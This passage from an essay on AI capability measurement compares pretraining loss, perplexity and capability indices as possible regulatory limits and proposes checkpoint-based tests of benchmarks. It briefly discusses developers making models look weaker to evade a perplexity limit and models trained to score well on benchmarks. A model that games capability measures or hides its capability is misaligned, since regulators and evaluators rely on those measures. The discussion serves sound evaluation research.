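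Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic with the company's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises. It misses gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Companies can shift the figure by changing how they train or test. And a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. The report gives Kaplan's examples, with each model's place on a capability index that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, as Epoch's does:

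| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four models, and the other three are nearly equal. On the index, however, o3 is 12 points ahead of GPT-4.5. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. If so, the two measures do not really conflict. The loss describes the model after pretraining and the index describes the model the company released, so Reynolds would say that the two figures are about different objects.

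But the evidence that loss misses something comes from a capability index, the kind of measure that an outside check was supposed to test. Someone who distrusted the index could say that reinforcement learning had mainly taught o3 to do well on benchmarks, and loss alone could not rule this out. However, the gain is too large for that to fully explain it, and there is plenty of other evidence that reasoning models can do more.

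A study of models with downloadable weights has the same difficulty. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each one's score on Epoch's index from its release date and the log-perplexity of its pretrained version. These two variables explained 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half as fast as the best open models improved overall.

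The link between perplexity and index scores gives the index some support. Ivanov measured perplexity on text newer than all the models' training data, so the text shares no questions with any benchmark. His results hardly changed when he used web text instead of code. If index scores depended mainly on which benchmarks Epoch included, perplexity would predict them poorly. The support is limited because larger and newer models tend to do better on everything. The 6.9 points that perplexity does not account for could come from real improvements after pretraining, from training aimed at benchmarks, or from both.

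Perplexity would also lose much of its value as a check once companies had a reason to manipulate it. Under a limit on perplexity, companies would want their models to look less capable than they are, the opposite of their incentive on benchmarks. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some tokens a probability of zero, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one.

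### Making models weaker on purpose

Critics of Weber's gravitational wave detector tested their own detectors by feeding them pulses of known energy. AI researchers can test a capability measure in a similar way by changing a model in a way whose effect they can predict, such as training it on more text. Companies save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. The checkpoints share a design and a source of data, but each later one has learned from more text and should predict new text better. A sound measure of general capability should therefore rank them roughly in the order they were saved. Biderman and colleagues (2023) published 154 checkpoints for each of their Pythia models, so outsiders can run this test, at least on small models.

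The test assumes that more training makes a model better. That can be false for a particular skill, since a model may lose one ability while gaining others. But this assumption is narrower than Qian and colleagues' assumption that a larger model in a family is stronger. The falling loss also gives researchers a reason, independent of the benchmark, to believe that more training improves the model.

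Checkpoints can also show how small a difference a benchmark can detect. Suppose the finished model scores 71% and the copy from halfway through training scores 70%, and the order sometimes reverses when researchers repeat the test. A one-point gap between two companies' models on that benchmark would then be very weak evidence that one is more capable than the other.

Changing a model's size or training should affect some abilities more than others. Zhou and colleagues compared models within three families and found that knowledge scores depended mostly on size, while models trained to reason at length did better on logical and quantitative reasoning. We would expect both results if the scales measure what their names suggest. The reasoning models also scored higher on understanding other minds, which is harder to interpret. Reasoning may help with social questions, or the social questions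 in benchmarks may mostly be logic puzzles about people.

Making a model that is known to be halfway between two others is much harder. An evaluator could imitate De Luc's mixtures by tossing a coin to decide whether a weak or a strong model answers each question. Suppose the two models' capabilities on the logistic scale are 0 and 4. On a benchmark of difficulty 2, they score 12% and 88%, so the mixture scores 50%, which implies a capability of 2. But the mixture scores 74% on a benchmark of difficulty 0, which implies 1.05, and 26% on one of difficulty 4, which implies 2.95. The mixture therefore has no single place on the scale. De Luc could at least argue that the heat one portion of water lost must equal the heat the other gained. There is no such principle for placing a mixture of models, so deliberate variation can test the order of a scale but not its intervals.

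Weber objected that real gravitational waves might differ from the test pulses, and the same objection applies here. A benchmark that ranks pretraining checkpoints correctly may not correctly rank models that differ in their reinforcement learning, as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet apparently do. In Kaplan's figures, the two models have nearly the same loss but are ten points apart on the index. Researchers would also need checkpoints from the reinforcement learning stage, and only the companies have those for the leading models.
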